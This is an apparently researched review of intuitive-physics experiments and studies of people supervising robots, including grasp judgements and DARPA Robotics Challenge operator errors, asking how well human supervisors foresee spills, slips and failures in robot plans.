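| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| One ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
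| Block tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.0% | 44.8% |

The second experiment tested whether participants had misread the question, either by taking "and" to mean "or" or by answering what would happen *if* the cannonball hit. It compared three wordings, including one that asked how likely it was "that both will happen" and put the grass before the collision. The gap stayed at about seven percentage points, with no reliable difference between wordings. The tower scenes also count against the "if" reading. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues argue that if people had taken the red block's weight as given, their ratings should have been well above 50%.

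This is hard to reconcile with the simulation theory. If the cannonball knocks the sphere onto the grass in four out of ten mental simulations, the sphere ends up on the grass in at least four. Random noise could occasionally reverse the order of two ratings, but it should not shift the average consistently in one direction. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues allow that people might combine their simulations in a biased way, or abandon simulation for some problems.

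The error doesn't seem to come from general carelessness with probability either. In follow-up work that Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention, people who did badly on the Linda problem also tended to do badly on problems about dice, but not on the physical ones. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new kinds of scene but not in others.

*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted a series of physical events in the wrong order. These mistakes could do more damage in practice than an error of a few percentage points.

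### Objects left out of the mental picture

The cannonball results are compatible with mental simulation if people leave some objects out of the simulation, as the theory's proponents suggest. Some people may imagine the sphere falling but forget to imagine the cannonball moving when they are asked only where the sphere will land, whereas a question about a collision requires them to imagine both moving.

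Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, turned this idea into a model. Let *H* be a hit by the cannonball, *G* the sphere ending up on the grass, and *s* the chance that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The model then predicts these two ratings:

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

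P(H and G) = P(H) × P(G | H)

Suppose the sphere is directly above the hole and can reach the grass only if the cannonball hits it. The cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting the sphere, and half of all hits knock the sphere onto the grass. Anyone who simulates the whole scene will give a 40% probability both to the single event (the sphere reaches the grass) and to the compound event (the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere reaches the grass). A person who leaves out the cannonball will give the single event 0%. If 13% of answers about the single event come from such partial simulations, its average rating falls to about 35%, and the compound event seems more likely.

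In this account, people don't overrate the detailed story. They underrate the plain outcome, because they have overlooked one of its causes.

To test the model, Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 versions of the scene, with the sphere in five positions and the cannonball on course for a direct hit, a glancing hit or a near miss. Under the model, the conjunction error should be large in some versions and absent in others. Across all 15 scenes, people rated the compound event 5.9 points lower than the single event, as logic requires. But in the four scenes most like those in *Broken Physics*, they rated it 9 points higher. The model fit best with people simulating the cannonball 87% of the time, and its predicted differences between the two ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.91.

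That fit is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the model's other inputs were the participants' own ratings of how likely a hit was and what would follow from it. The high correlation therefore shows that people's answers were related to each other in the way the model predicts, not that their physical predictions were accurate. People also made the error in a few scenes where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scene, so it is still unknown whether partial simulation explains the error with the block towers.

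The 87% is a group average, so the data can't show whether 13% of people always forgot the cannonball or everyone forgot it 13% of the time. The difference matters a lot for a plan's safety. If a few supervisors always overlook the same thing, they could be trained or replaced, but if everyone occasionally forgets, a second person should check the plan.

### One moving object at a time

Even someone who remembers every object may not be able to imagine them all moving. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, ran nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched one or two animated objects move and vanish, then imagined the rest of the motion up to a set point, such as a ball's landing. With one object, their estimates agreed with the true answers. With two, their estimates changed markedly, and a model that moves one object at a time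 fitted them better than a model that moves both together.

A simple version of the one-at-a-time model predicts errors in timing. Suppose one ball should land after 1 second and another after 1.5 seconds. Someone who imagines them falling together gets both times right, but someone who follows one ball to the ground before starting on the other will expect the later landing at 2.5 seconds, which is one second late.

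Balaban and Ullman found that the limit didn't come from difficulty in giving two responses. It remained when the objects disappeared naturally behind something and when the physics was extremely simple. Strong cues that the two objects belonged together weakened the limit but didn't remove it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), participants did far better when two balls stayed visible until impact, but offering them extra money for correct answers didn't appear to help. The researchers had expected a limit of three or four objects.

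People can picture only about three or four still items at once. An article in the magazine Undark describes experiments in which an indirect measure of mental imagery fell to chance once people had to hold about that many in mind. So a supervisor might be able to picture where a tray, a jug and a gripper are but not imagine them moving separately.

The finding seems hard to reconcile with the block-tower experiments, in which a program that moves ten blocks at once matched people's judgements well. Perhaps people treat a tower as a single group, or stop as soon as they imagine one block coming loose. Either explanation could reconcile the results, but there is little evidence for either yet.

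### Liquids, cloth and other soft materials

*Understanding the surface orientation of liquids* (1991) reports that in earlier studies, about 40% of adults behaved as if they didn't know that water stays level when its container tilts. In the paper's own experiments, people made this mistake because they misunderstood the problem and tried to work out the water's angle relative to the container instead of the room. Presenting the problem differently changed both how people understood it and how accurately they answered.

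People do better at predicting where liquid will flow. Bates and colleagues showed participants a still picture of water or honey held above solid obstacles. Participants estimated what percentage of the liquid would end up to the right of a divider or, in another experiment, in a cup. They could roughly predict the flow, even through complicated obstacles, and they gave different answers for water and honey.

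The model that best matched their answers treats a liquid as a collection of particles. At each small time step, it estimates the density and pressure around each particle from its neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, then moves the particle accordingly. Different rules for how the particles interact make the liquid runny or sticky. This model did better than one built on a simple rule and better than a neural network that treated the task as pattern recognition.

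The model that best matched people's answers used only about 100 particles, or even fewer. Video games use 1,000 to 10,000, and engineering and film graphics may need between 100,000 and 10 million. If 100 particles represented a litre of water in a jug, each would stand for 10 ml, or two teaspoons. A model that coarse could show whether most of the water stays in the jug, but not whether a teaspoon of it spills. The particle count is inferred from people's answers rather than measured in the brain, but it suggests that small spills are the hardest to foresee.

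Bates and colleagues found that people consistently underestimated the energy of splashing liquid. A supervisor with the same bias might expect a spill to stay closer to its container than it will.

Familiarity may make liquids easier to judge than their physics would suggest. Bates and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged the path of water leaving a hose better than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the two problems are much the same. Most people have more experience with garden hoses than with balls rolling through curved tubes.

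People may find cloth and other soft objects harder to predict than liquids. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled towel may need hundreds. Programmers use particle methods for soft objects as well as liquids, so the mind could in principle do something similar. The experiments with water and honey don't test whether it does so for soft objects, and participants predicted only the overall division of a liquid, where small errors can cancel out. Whether a towel catches on a hook, or a bag of rice slumps out of a gripper, can depend on a single fold or on where the weight has settled, and a rough mental picture would probably leave out that detail.

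### Wrong on paper, right with the ball

Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave students three forms of the same problem, in which a ball is swinging on a cord when the cord is cut. The ball drops straight down if the cord is cut at the very end of a swing, when the ball is momentarily still. Otherwise the ball is moving when released, so it falls along a parabola.

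In the catching task, students moved a bucket on a screen to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. They couldn't see the ball fall in either task, so they had to predict its path. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

In the bucket task, correct physics plus some noise described the answers of 24 of the 32 students better than any of the false rules did. When drawing paths on paper, only 7 of the 32 were roughly right, and about 2 got all four paths right. The students did not simply divide into those who understood the physics and those who didn't, since none of the eight whose bucket answers best fitted a false rule drew paths that followed the same rule. A student's catches predicted that student's other catches reasonably well (an average correlation of 0.52)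 but did not reliably predict the drawings (0.17).

Students' average bucket positions correlated with the correct ones at 0.97, which can make their answers seem more accurate than they were. The release points are so far apart that almost any sensible answer produces a high correlation. The landing points implied by the students' drawings correlated at 0.95, even though most of the drawings were wrong. Students also made consistent errors with the bucket, usually placing it too close to the centre of the screen.

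Davis and Marcus treat this sort of inconsistency as evidence against the simulation theory. Smith, Battaglia and Vul conclude instead that people have separate systems of physical knowledge and that the task determines which one they use. Both interpretations fit the data, and both imply that a supervisor's answer will depend on how someone asks the question.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul found no evidence that watching the pendulum move led students to use more accurate physics. The students in the first experiment had seen only still diagrams. In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the ball's path on a screen, and about half of them saw the pendulum swing first. Seeing it swing changed their drawings, but only because it gave them a better idea of the ball's speed.

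Reading a list of steps seems closer to drawing an object's path than to catching the object. The supervisor works from a static description, has time to reason in words, and doesn't act on the object. The resemblance is only partial, because a supervisor usually gives a yes or no, as in the block-tower experiments, rather than a whole path. Animating the plan would supply the speeds that a list of steps leaves out, but if the second pendulum experiment is a guide, animation alone would not make the supervisor reason like someone using the bucket to catch the object.

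A supervisor who stands next to the robot with a hand out to steady the jug is doing something much more like catching. A supervisor working on a screen might also draw on the more accurate kind of knowledge if the approval form asked them to mark where the jug will come to rest, instead of clicking "approve". The pendulum results make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work for robot plans.

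### Training, practice and feedback

Physics courses do not reliably correct people's false beliefs. Many of the students with misconceptions in the study by McCloskey and colleagues had taken such courses. A course may teach someone to solve a problem they recognise as physics without changing what they expect to happen when a tray stops suddenly.

Practice doesn't always help either, as the block towers showed. In the pendulum study, each student made 240 attempts at catching and 240 at releasing, and after each one they found out only whether the ball had landed in the bucket. The researchers had hidden the ball's path to keep learning to a minimum, and they found no evidence that the students learned from the attempts.

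A supervisor who hears only that a plan failed can't tell which part of the prediction to correct. A report of "water on the shelf", for example, doesn't show whether the gripper slipped, the tray dipped or the arm started too fast. A recording of the failure would be far more useful.

These findings come from students tested in a single session, so an operator who has watched the same arm move thousands of trays could still be good at predicting what it will do. The hose result suggests that experience with a particular object may help more than knowledge of general principles. If so, an operator's skill might not carry over to a new gripper or new trays.

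### Do people know when they are wrong?

An unreliable prediction is less dangerous if the supervisor realises it is unreliable and asks for a closer look. People seem to register uncertainty to some extent. In the study with the ball and the hole, Hamrick and colleagues found that people took longer to judge outcomes on which they disagreed with one another. In pilot tests for the cannonball study by Bass and colleagues, people's certainty ratings corresponded to whether the cannonball was heading for a direct hit, a glancing hit or a near miss.

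Anyone can see those uncertainties in the scene, but the limits of one's own imagination are harder to notice. Ullman told the Harvard Gazette that he can close his eyes and see a tower of blocks falling, and that "it doesn't feel limited". A person who has left an object out of a mental simulation would also have no reason to feel unsure, because the simulation still runs without it.

The conjunction results also show that people's stated probabilities can't all be well calibrated. In the first cannonball experiment, people gave an average chance of 37.4% that the sphere would land on the grass, and 44.7% that there would be a hit and the sphere would then land on the grass. The second outcome can't happen more often than the first because it includes it, so at least one average must be off by 3.6 points or more, whatever the true frequencies were.

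That is a small minimum. It doesn't measure overconfidence, because none of these results compares how sure people felt with how often they were right. Checking whether a supervisor who feels 90% sure is right about 90% of the time requires a record of that supervisor's own predictions and their outcomes.

### Back to the tray

What follows is inference, not a finding about supervisors. Take again the robot arm, the tray and the full jug.

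Suppose a robot arm is carrying a jug on a smooth tray, and the tray hits the lip of a shelf and stops dead. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the jug slides about 4 cm if the tray was moving at 0.5 m/s and about 17 cm if it was moving at 1 m/s. A supervisor who expects a carried object to stop when its carrier stops will see no danger in either case. If the arm instead swings the tray round a corner and the jug slides off, the jug will carry on in a straight line, so a supervisor who expects it to keep curving will watch the wrong spot.

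The supervisor may not think of the lip of the shelf at all. Suppose the tray has a 20% chance of catching on the lip, and the water spills 90% of the time if it catches and 2% of the time if it doesn't. The true chance of a spill is then about 20%, but a supervisor who doesn't consider the lip will estimate 2%. The same supervisor may say 18% when asked how likely the tray is to catch on the lip and spill the water. The two answers contradict each other, and the 2% is wrong. In the experiment by Bass and colleagues, people sometimes left out a cannonball flying across the middle of the screen. The lip of a shelf is much easier to overlook, so questions that name the likely obstacles should help.

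The supervisor can perhaps imagine the tray and the jug as a single object while they move together, but not once the jug begins to slide as the gripper opens. It may be better to go through the plan several times, following first the jug, then the gripper, then the jug's handle, than to picture everything at once. The supervisor should also check the order of events separately. A plan in which the gripper lets go just before the tray is fully on the shelf has the same steps as a safe one, and a supervisor who mentally swaps those two events will approve it.

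The supervisor has to check the water separately, because it can spill even if nothing slides or tips. If the tray dips by 10 degrees as it crosses the gap, the jug tilts but the water's surface stays level, so in a jug 10 cm across the water climbs about 9 mm up the lower side. If the jug was filled to 5 mm below the rim, some of the water will spill. A supervisor who pictures the surface tilting with the jug won't expect this. One who pictures the water more accurately, but without much detail, may correctly predict that nearly all of it stays in the jug and still miss the teaspoonful that runs into a power socket.

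## What do experiments show when people judge a robot's actions?

Only a few experiments have compared people's judgements of a robot with what the robot then did. In some, people stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. In others, they predict whether a grip will hold, whether a task will succeed, or merely where the robot will go next. People seem to do well when they watch a mistake unfold and less well when they judge from a picture beforehand, although none of these experiments compared the two on the same task.

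### Stopping a robot that is about to fail

The most detailed study tests failure detection. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person supervised 64 placements and could take hold of the arm at any moment and push it towards the right hole.

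The researchers decided in advance how often the robot would fail. Half the participants supervised a good robot, which would succeed in 75% of trials if left alone, and the other half supervised a poor one, which would succeed in 25%. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour. In the rest, it missed the holes and put the shape down near the right one. The robot followed fixed paths, but participants believed it was learning from their corrections. They also believed they would earn more if it succeeded more often, though everyone received the full bonus.

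People who notice that the arm is heading for the wrong hole are mostly predicting an action, while judging whether a square will drop into its hole or land beside it is closer to predicting an outcome. Wang and colleagues give a single error rate for both kinds of failure, so it is unclear which people missed more often. Both were easier to judge than a plan on a screen, because participants could wait to see where the arm was going.

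According to the paper, participants failed to correct more of the poor robot's planned failures (11.3%) than the good robot's (2.8%), but needlessly corrected more of the good robot's sound placements (9.8%) than the poor robot's (2.0%). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the good robot too much and the poor robot too little. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

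The timing of the corrections fits that explanation. When the arm took the ordinary, efficient path, participants let the poor robot complete about 95% of the movement before they stepped in, and the good robot about 86%. Someone who steps in earlier has seen less of the movement and is more likely to correct a placement that would have worked. But the rate of needless corrections of the good robot varied between people (mean 9.8%, standard deviation 17 percentage points), so a minority of participants probably made most of them.

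Wang and colleagues also varied how the arm moved. Each participant saw predictable motion, legible motion that revealed the goal early, or motion that first headed for a hole the robot wasn't going to use. The type of motion made no significant difference to how accurately participants corrected the robot. Legible motion shows which hole the robot is aiming for, but that is little help when the robot is aiming for the right place and will land slightly off. The study had only ten people for each combination of robot and motion, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

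Practice helped a little. People missed fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first. Unlike the students in the pendulum study, they could see each mistake as it happened.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some robots learn by treating the absence of a correction as approval. For such a robot, it matters how many of the uncorrected trials were failures. Let *b* be the base rate of failure, *m* the share of failures that people missed, and *u* the share of sound trials that people corrected needlessly. Then:

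share of uncorrected trials that would fail = *b* × *m* / (*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *u*))

With the published rates, this comes to about 26% for the poor robot and 1% for the good one. Wang and colleagues report the opposite order, with 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one.

Averaging over participants can't explain the gap. If 75% of the poor robot's 64 placements were planned failures, each participant faced 48 of them and missed 11.3%, or 5.4 on average. Even if participants had left all 64 placements uncorrected, those 5.4 failures would still be 8.5% of the total, about twice the reported 4.1%.

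One possible explanation is that the labels for the two robots changed places somewhere in the analysis. The paper's count of corrections allows a check:

| | Worked out from the published rates | Worked out with the two missed-correction rates exchanged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of the poor robot | 1,287 | 1,409 | 1,411 |
| Corrections of the good robot | 608 | 567 | 539 |
| Uncorrected trials that would fail, poor robot | 26% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
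| Uncorrected trials that would fail, good robot | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Swapping the missed-correction rates brings the calculated number of corrections much closer to the reported count. It also gives shares of 7.9% and 4.0%, which are close to the reported 7.1% and 4.1% if those two figures were also swapped. Making both swaps also makes the paper's separate figures for later trials consistent with one another.

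If that is what happened, the finding on misses reverses. People would have missed 11.3% of the good robot's failures and only 2.8% of the poor robot's, as the researchers originally expected. The good robot's supervisors would then have done worse on both misses and false alarms. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell, so until someone checks the original data, the study is not good evidence that people miss more failures with a poor robot or with a good one.

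On either reading, participants handled at least 90% of the placements correctly, far better than the 66% that people managed with the block towers. But these participants watched a slow arm repeat the same simple task, and they usually had more than ten seconds before they needed to act.

### Will the grip hold?

Judging a grasp from a picture isolates outcome prediction better, because nothing moves and the result depends on friction and force. In *Visual cues used to evaluate grasps from images* (2016), people saw front and side views of a robot hand holding an object and rated from 1 to 5 how successful the grasp would be. The researchers knew which grasps had worked.

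Most of the wrong predictions were misses, where people expected a grasp to hold and it didn't. That alone doesn't prove people were too optimistic. Suppose 70 of 100 grasps fail, and people misjudge 30% of the successful grasps and 30% of the failed ones. They will wrongly approve 21 grasps and wrongly reject 9, so most of their errors will be misses even though they have no bias.

The problem was worse for grasps that looked human. People seem to have judged the robot's hand partly by what their own hand could do. A person holding a jug that way can feel it start to slip and squeeze harder, which many robot hands can't do. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this. Participants looked at the robot's fingers, wrist and arm, and at the top and centre line of the object, but they did not use the points where the fingers touched it, which largely determine whether the object slips.

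This resembles the suspected mistake with the one-armed robot, whose plan people may have judged as if it were a person's. A supervisor checking the tray plan could approve a natural-looking grip on the tray's edge without considering how little of the gripper's surface touches the tray.

People's ratings of grasps still contain useful information, at least when researchers combine many of them. In *Using Crowdsourcing to Generate Surrogate Training Data for Robotic Grasp Prediction*, Unrath, Zhang and colleagues (2014) trained two versions of software to predict whether a grasp would work, one on people's ratings of pictures and the other on physical tests with a robot. For some kinds of grasp, the version trained on ratings was almost as accurate as the one trained on physical tests. Popular Science reports that the pictures showed 522 finger positions on nine everyday objects, and that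 the team tested the grasps by having a three-fingered hand lift and shake the objects.

This doesn't measure how accurate any one person was. If nine people each judge a grasp correctly 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. A supervisor working alone doesn't get this benefit, and nine supervisors wouldn't gain much if they all made the same mistake, such as trusting a grip because it looked human.

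People do better when they plan the grasp themselves. Balasubramanian, Brook and Matsuoka (2010) let people take hold of a robot's hand and guide it into position around an object, then used what these grasps had in common to make the robot's own grasps more secure. The people's grasps were much like those of an automated planner, except that people lined up the robot's wrist with the main axes of the object, while the planner chose arbitrary angles. In preliminary tests, the aligned grasps were significantly more reliable, succeeding about 93% of the time against 77%.

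In the grasp studies, people knew something useful about gripping that the automated planner lacked, but people judging from pictures approved too many bad grasps. This contrast fits the pendulum study, in which students could catch a ball whose path they couldn't draw. It is only suggestive, because the grasp studies used different measures and did not test the same people on the same grasps. A supervisor who doubts a grip might still do better to move the robot's hand, where possible, than to study another photograph.

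### Predicting success from a track record

Supervisors of household robots may know little about a plan except how often similar ones have worked. An online study by Sheidlower and colleagues tested how people use this information to predict whether a robot will succeed. These predictions are coarse, because success depends as much on the robot's general competence as on the physics of the scene.

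The analysis covered 101 people, who judged 16 real tasks, such as stacking cups, closing an oven door and moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. For each task, they saw a picture of the robot before it moved and up to four pieces of information, including the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and its record of successes and failures on a similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random so that the chance of seeing a success matched the robot's real success rate.

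Of the information people were given, only the estimated success rate made their predictions more accurate, and even then they were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, and predicting success whenever the stated rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because they rated their agreement with the statement that they were confident the robot would succeed, rather than answering yes or no. The researchers counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, so someone who chose "neutral" for a task with an 80% success rate, perhaps out of caution, counted as predicting failure. A direct question would probably have produced better scores.

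In the same study, when people were most confident, the robot's average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues take this as a possible sign that people's confidence did not match the robot's performance. But the tasks left little room for a higher figure. The robot's success rate was 80% on seven of the 16 tasks and 100% on one, so a person who reserved "strongly agree" for those eight tasks would still have averaged only 82.5%. Agreement ratings also don't measure how likely people think a statement is to be true.

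Descriptions of how the robot might fail did not make people's predictions of success or failure more accurate. This isn't surprising, since a description like "it may drop the can" includes a possible failure but not how often it happens. People nevertheless felt better informed when they had the descriptions, and 63% called the robot's own failure estimates useful, compared with 79% for its estimated success rate. The descriptions might still help people notice a failure sooner, but the study did not test this.

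A supervisor of a real robot would have worse information than these participants did. The "estimates" were the robots' actual results from published tests, relabelled for the study, and a robot estimating its own chances would be less accurate. Even the actual results were rough, because for 11 of the 16 tasks they came from only five attempts. A robot that succeeds in four out of five attempts could have a long-run success rate between about 28% and 99%.

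Success rates also don't measure how bad a failure would be. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 14 people in a university lobby watched a robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes fail. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. Both were judging whether an outcome would be acceptable, the last of the four things a supervisor has to judge.

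### Guessing the robot's next move

Researchers know more about how well people predict a robot's actions, and people can be good at this when the robot's planning takes them into account. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu et al., 2018) defines a plan's *t*-predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions will correctly guess all the rest. If a plan's 1-predictability is very high, such an observer can almost always guess the remaining actions after seeing the first.

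Their model applies the idea of cost from the theory of legible motion to whole sequences of actions. It gives each way of finishing the task a probability proportional to exp(−β*c*), where *c* is the cost, such as the distance travelled, and β sets how strongly people expect efficiency. Suppose a robot clearing a table has two ways to finish after its first stop, one 10 metres long and the other 11. With β equal to 1 per metre, an observer will expect the shorter one with 73% probability. If a different first stop leaves routes of 10 and 14 metres, the probability rises to 98%. Choosing that stop may make the whole trip longer, but it makes the rest of the route easier to predict.

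In an online test, 200 people watched a cartoon robot visit none, one or two of its targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected. The model's predictions of their accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.87. After seeing one move, people predicted best when the robot had chosen a route meant to be predictable from that point, and less well when it had taken the shortest route. Fourteen people then worked alongside a real wheeled robot, steering a toy robot to reach some of the targets first. They succeeded more often when the wheeled robot's first move made its plan clear, and 12 of the 14 preferred it to move this way.

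People disliked some robots that they could predict well. One version made two odd-looking moves at the start so that the rest would be clear, and participants often called it confusing or frustrating. A supervisor might therefore reject a plan because its opening looks strange, even though that opening makes the rest easy to follow.

In these experiments, nothing could fall, spill or break, and the only cost was distance, so they tested action prediction alone.

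People predict a robot's motion better after watching it for a while, but the improvement is limited. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), 25 people watched videos of a two-armed robot reaching for a bottle and picked which of three motions they expected. They were right 62% of the time before training and 77% after seeing 13 examples. Accuracy did not improve for bottle positions at the edges of the table that the examples had left out. When the robot moved less naturally, using its shoulder more and its wrist less, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%, and showing people up to 29 examples did not raise it further.

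Dragan and Srinivasa then asked 16 people to stand beside the real robot, as close as they could while feeling confident that the arm would not hit them. This was closer to outcome prediction than the video task, because participants had to foresee a possible collision. Before seeing the robot move, they stood about 84 cm from the arm on average, although it could reach 114 cm. After the training videos, they moved about 19 cm closer. Their average distance was then almost exactly the safe one for that reaching motion, but 8 of the 16 stood too close.

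An average can hide this sort of danger when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. If supervisors' guesses of the safe speed for a full jug are correct on average, about half of them may still be choosing a speed that spills the water. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, since it would discourage people from trusting the robot too much. Giving up predictability seems unwise if people have to work next to the arm, and the difference in this test was small (5 of 8 people stood too close with natural motion and 3 of 8 with unnatural motion).

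A supervisor who predicts a robot's next move also has to guess what the robot can perceive. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed people videos of a humanoid robot that pointed to one of two baskets when asked where a ball was. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to find out which arm they expected the robot to raise.

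With a thick curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked towards an arm in advance expected the robot to have missed the switch, as a person would have. With a transparent curtain, people were divided, and four out of ten looked towards the arm that the robot would raise if it couldn't see through the curtain. Unlike a person, the robots then either saw through the thick curtain or failed to see through the transparent one. Only 26% of people's first predictions were right, but this rose to 64% on the second trial and about 70% by the fifth.

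Telling people beforehand what the robot could perceive was less clearly effective. Those who read a sentence about this got 63% of their predictions right, compared with 44% for those who didn't, but the study was so small that the difference could be due to chance. The sentence did significantly improve predictions about the robot that could see through a thick curtain.

Supervisors who misjudge what a robot perceives can also misjudge what its plan will do. If the robot's depth camera fails to register a clear plastic jug, the robot may plan a tray's path as though the jug weren't there. A supervisor who can see the jug will probably assume that the robot can too.

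### What nobody seems to have measured

None of these studies asked supervisors to predict a specific physical result, such as a slip or a spill, from a robot's plan and then ran the plan on a real robot to count misses and false alarms. The grasp study comes closest, but it used pictures of a single moment. The PerceptTwin user study did use plans, but it tested whether a simulation helps people judge them. The studies also didn't ask people to predict how liquids, cloth or stacks of loose objects would behave when a robot handled them. Experiments on intuitive physics suggest that small but damaging errors are likely in these cases.

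Sheidlower and colleagues also say it remains unclear whether people become well calibrated to a robot they watch repeatedly. Nobody in these studies supervised the same robot for weeks, and most participants were members of the public or people from around a university. An experienced operator might do much better, or might have stopped watching closely.

It would also help to know whether people who are good at judging block towers are good at judging grasps. If they are, an employer could choose supervisors with a short test on a screen. The weak link between catching and drawing in the pendulum study gives some reason to doubt that the skill is so general.

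The ordinary case, in which the robot nearly always succeeds, is the hardest to study. If supervisors miss 20% of bad plans, measuring that rate to within five percentage points requires about 250 bad plans. If 5% of plans are bad, people have to judge about 5,000 plans to encounter that many. Experimenters avoid this by making failures common. The good robot in the study by Wang and colleagues failed in a quarter of its trials, and the robots in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues failed in about a third. But supervisors who expect a failure every few minutes may watch quite differently from those who haven't seen one all week, so these error rates may not apply to a robot that rarely fails.

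## How have supervisors fared in real operations?

Most people in the laboratory studies had about an hour's experience with their robot. Operators at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge had practised for months, and NASA employs people to plan drives for its Mars rovers. Both groups have had to judge physical plans with a lot at stake. But nobody set out to measure their foresight, so the published accounts explain some failures and leave out nearly all the correct predictions.

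### Operators under pressure

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, in which robots had been of little help. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) describes a course on which each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, climb out, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb four stairs. The operators worked remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded.

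Operators marked targets in camera images and laser scans, and software planned how the robot would step or reach. The operators could correct the plan before the robot moved, so they were supervisors for much of the run, although they sometimes took over and moved one of the robot's limbs themselves.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, asked the teams what had gone wrong. The top six teams all had major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* lists those six as KAIST, IHMC, Carnegie Mellon (CMU), NimbRo, RoboSimian and MIT. Atkeson and colleagues came away believing that the problem was the operators, not the robots as they had thought before the contest. They also credit the operators for the robots' good performance.

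The researchers had a stake in the question because they belonged to WPI-CMU, a team that had gone slowly on purpose. One of their aims was to settle a dispute with CMU's other team, whose robot had hurried and fallen. They found that hurrying caused problems for operators but found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. The self-reports were also voluntary, and a team might blame its operator to avoid blaming its software, or the reverse.

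### How many were errors of foresight?

"Operator error" can mean forgetting a step in a procedure or misjudging what a push will do. Boston Engineering (2022), which led the team DARPA chose to study how operators and robots worked together, lists typical problems. The table combines some of these with examples from the teams' own reports.

| What happened | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| An operator missed a step when changing the robot's state | Slip |
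| An operator tried to turn a valve that the robot hadn't gripped | Wrong picture of the scene |
| A robot drove its vehicle into barriers | Wrong picture of the scene, perhaps also a wrong prediction |
| An undetected bug helped cause IHMC's fall on the stairs | Software fault |
| AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the ground level by 4 cm and fell | Perception error in the robot |
| KAIST's drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with | Unforeseen physical difference |
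| Friction varied and caused trouble for CMU's robot, CHIMP | Unforeseen physical difference |

In the valve case, as with the block near the edge of the shelf, operators could reason correctly about physics and still fail because they started from wrong information about the scene. When the connection was poor, they worked from an old laser scan, and the virtual valve on their screen could be in the wrong place. The robot then made all the right movements with its hand beside the valve.

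The drill bit and friction cases are closer to failures of physical foresight, because the teams had planned for slightly different conditions. But finding out the drill bit's length would have required measuring it, which more careful mental simulation could not replace.

The driving task gives the clearest sign that operators struggled to predict physical effects. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report that WPI-CMU's operators could easily steer the vehicle even with delayed images, but found it difficult to control its speed by telling the robot to press the accelerator. An operator can see a bend in the road in an image, but the effect of a command to the robot's ankle depends on how the ankle moves the pedal and how the vehicle responds. The team handed speed control to software, and credits this change and a better display with making the driving reliable.

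Another hard case was a surprise task in which the robot had to pull a plug from one socket and push it into another. According to Boston Engineering, 29.6% of attempts involved a critical incident other than a fall or reset, against 14.3% for a task that only required pushing down a lever. The plug was on a flexible cable, and once a robot had dropped it, no team was seen trying to pick it up again. In most teams' displays, the virtual plug also stayed where it was when the robot moved the real one, so the operators had to imagine its new position. One team, AIST, instead looked through a camera on the robot's other arm and moved the virtual plug to match. Poor prediction can't explain all of the higher incident rate, because there are more ways to fail with a plug than with a lever.

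In these examples, slips and misunderstandings of the scene seem to have done more damage than wrong beliefs about how objects move. This is an impression from a list of cases, and nobody has sorted all the teams' errors this way.

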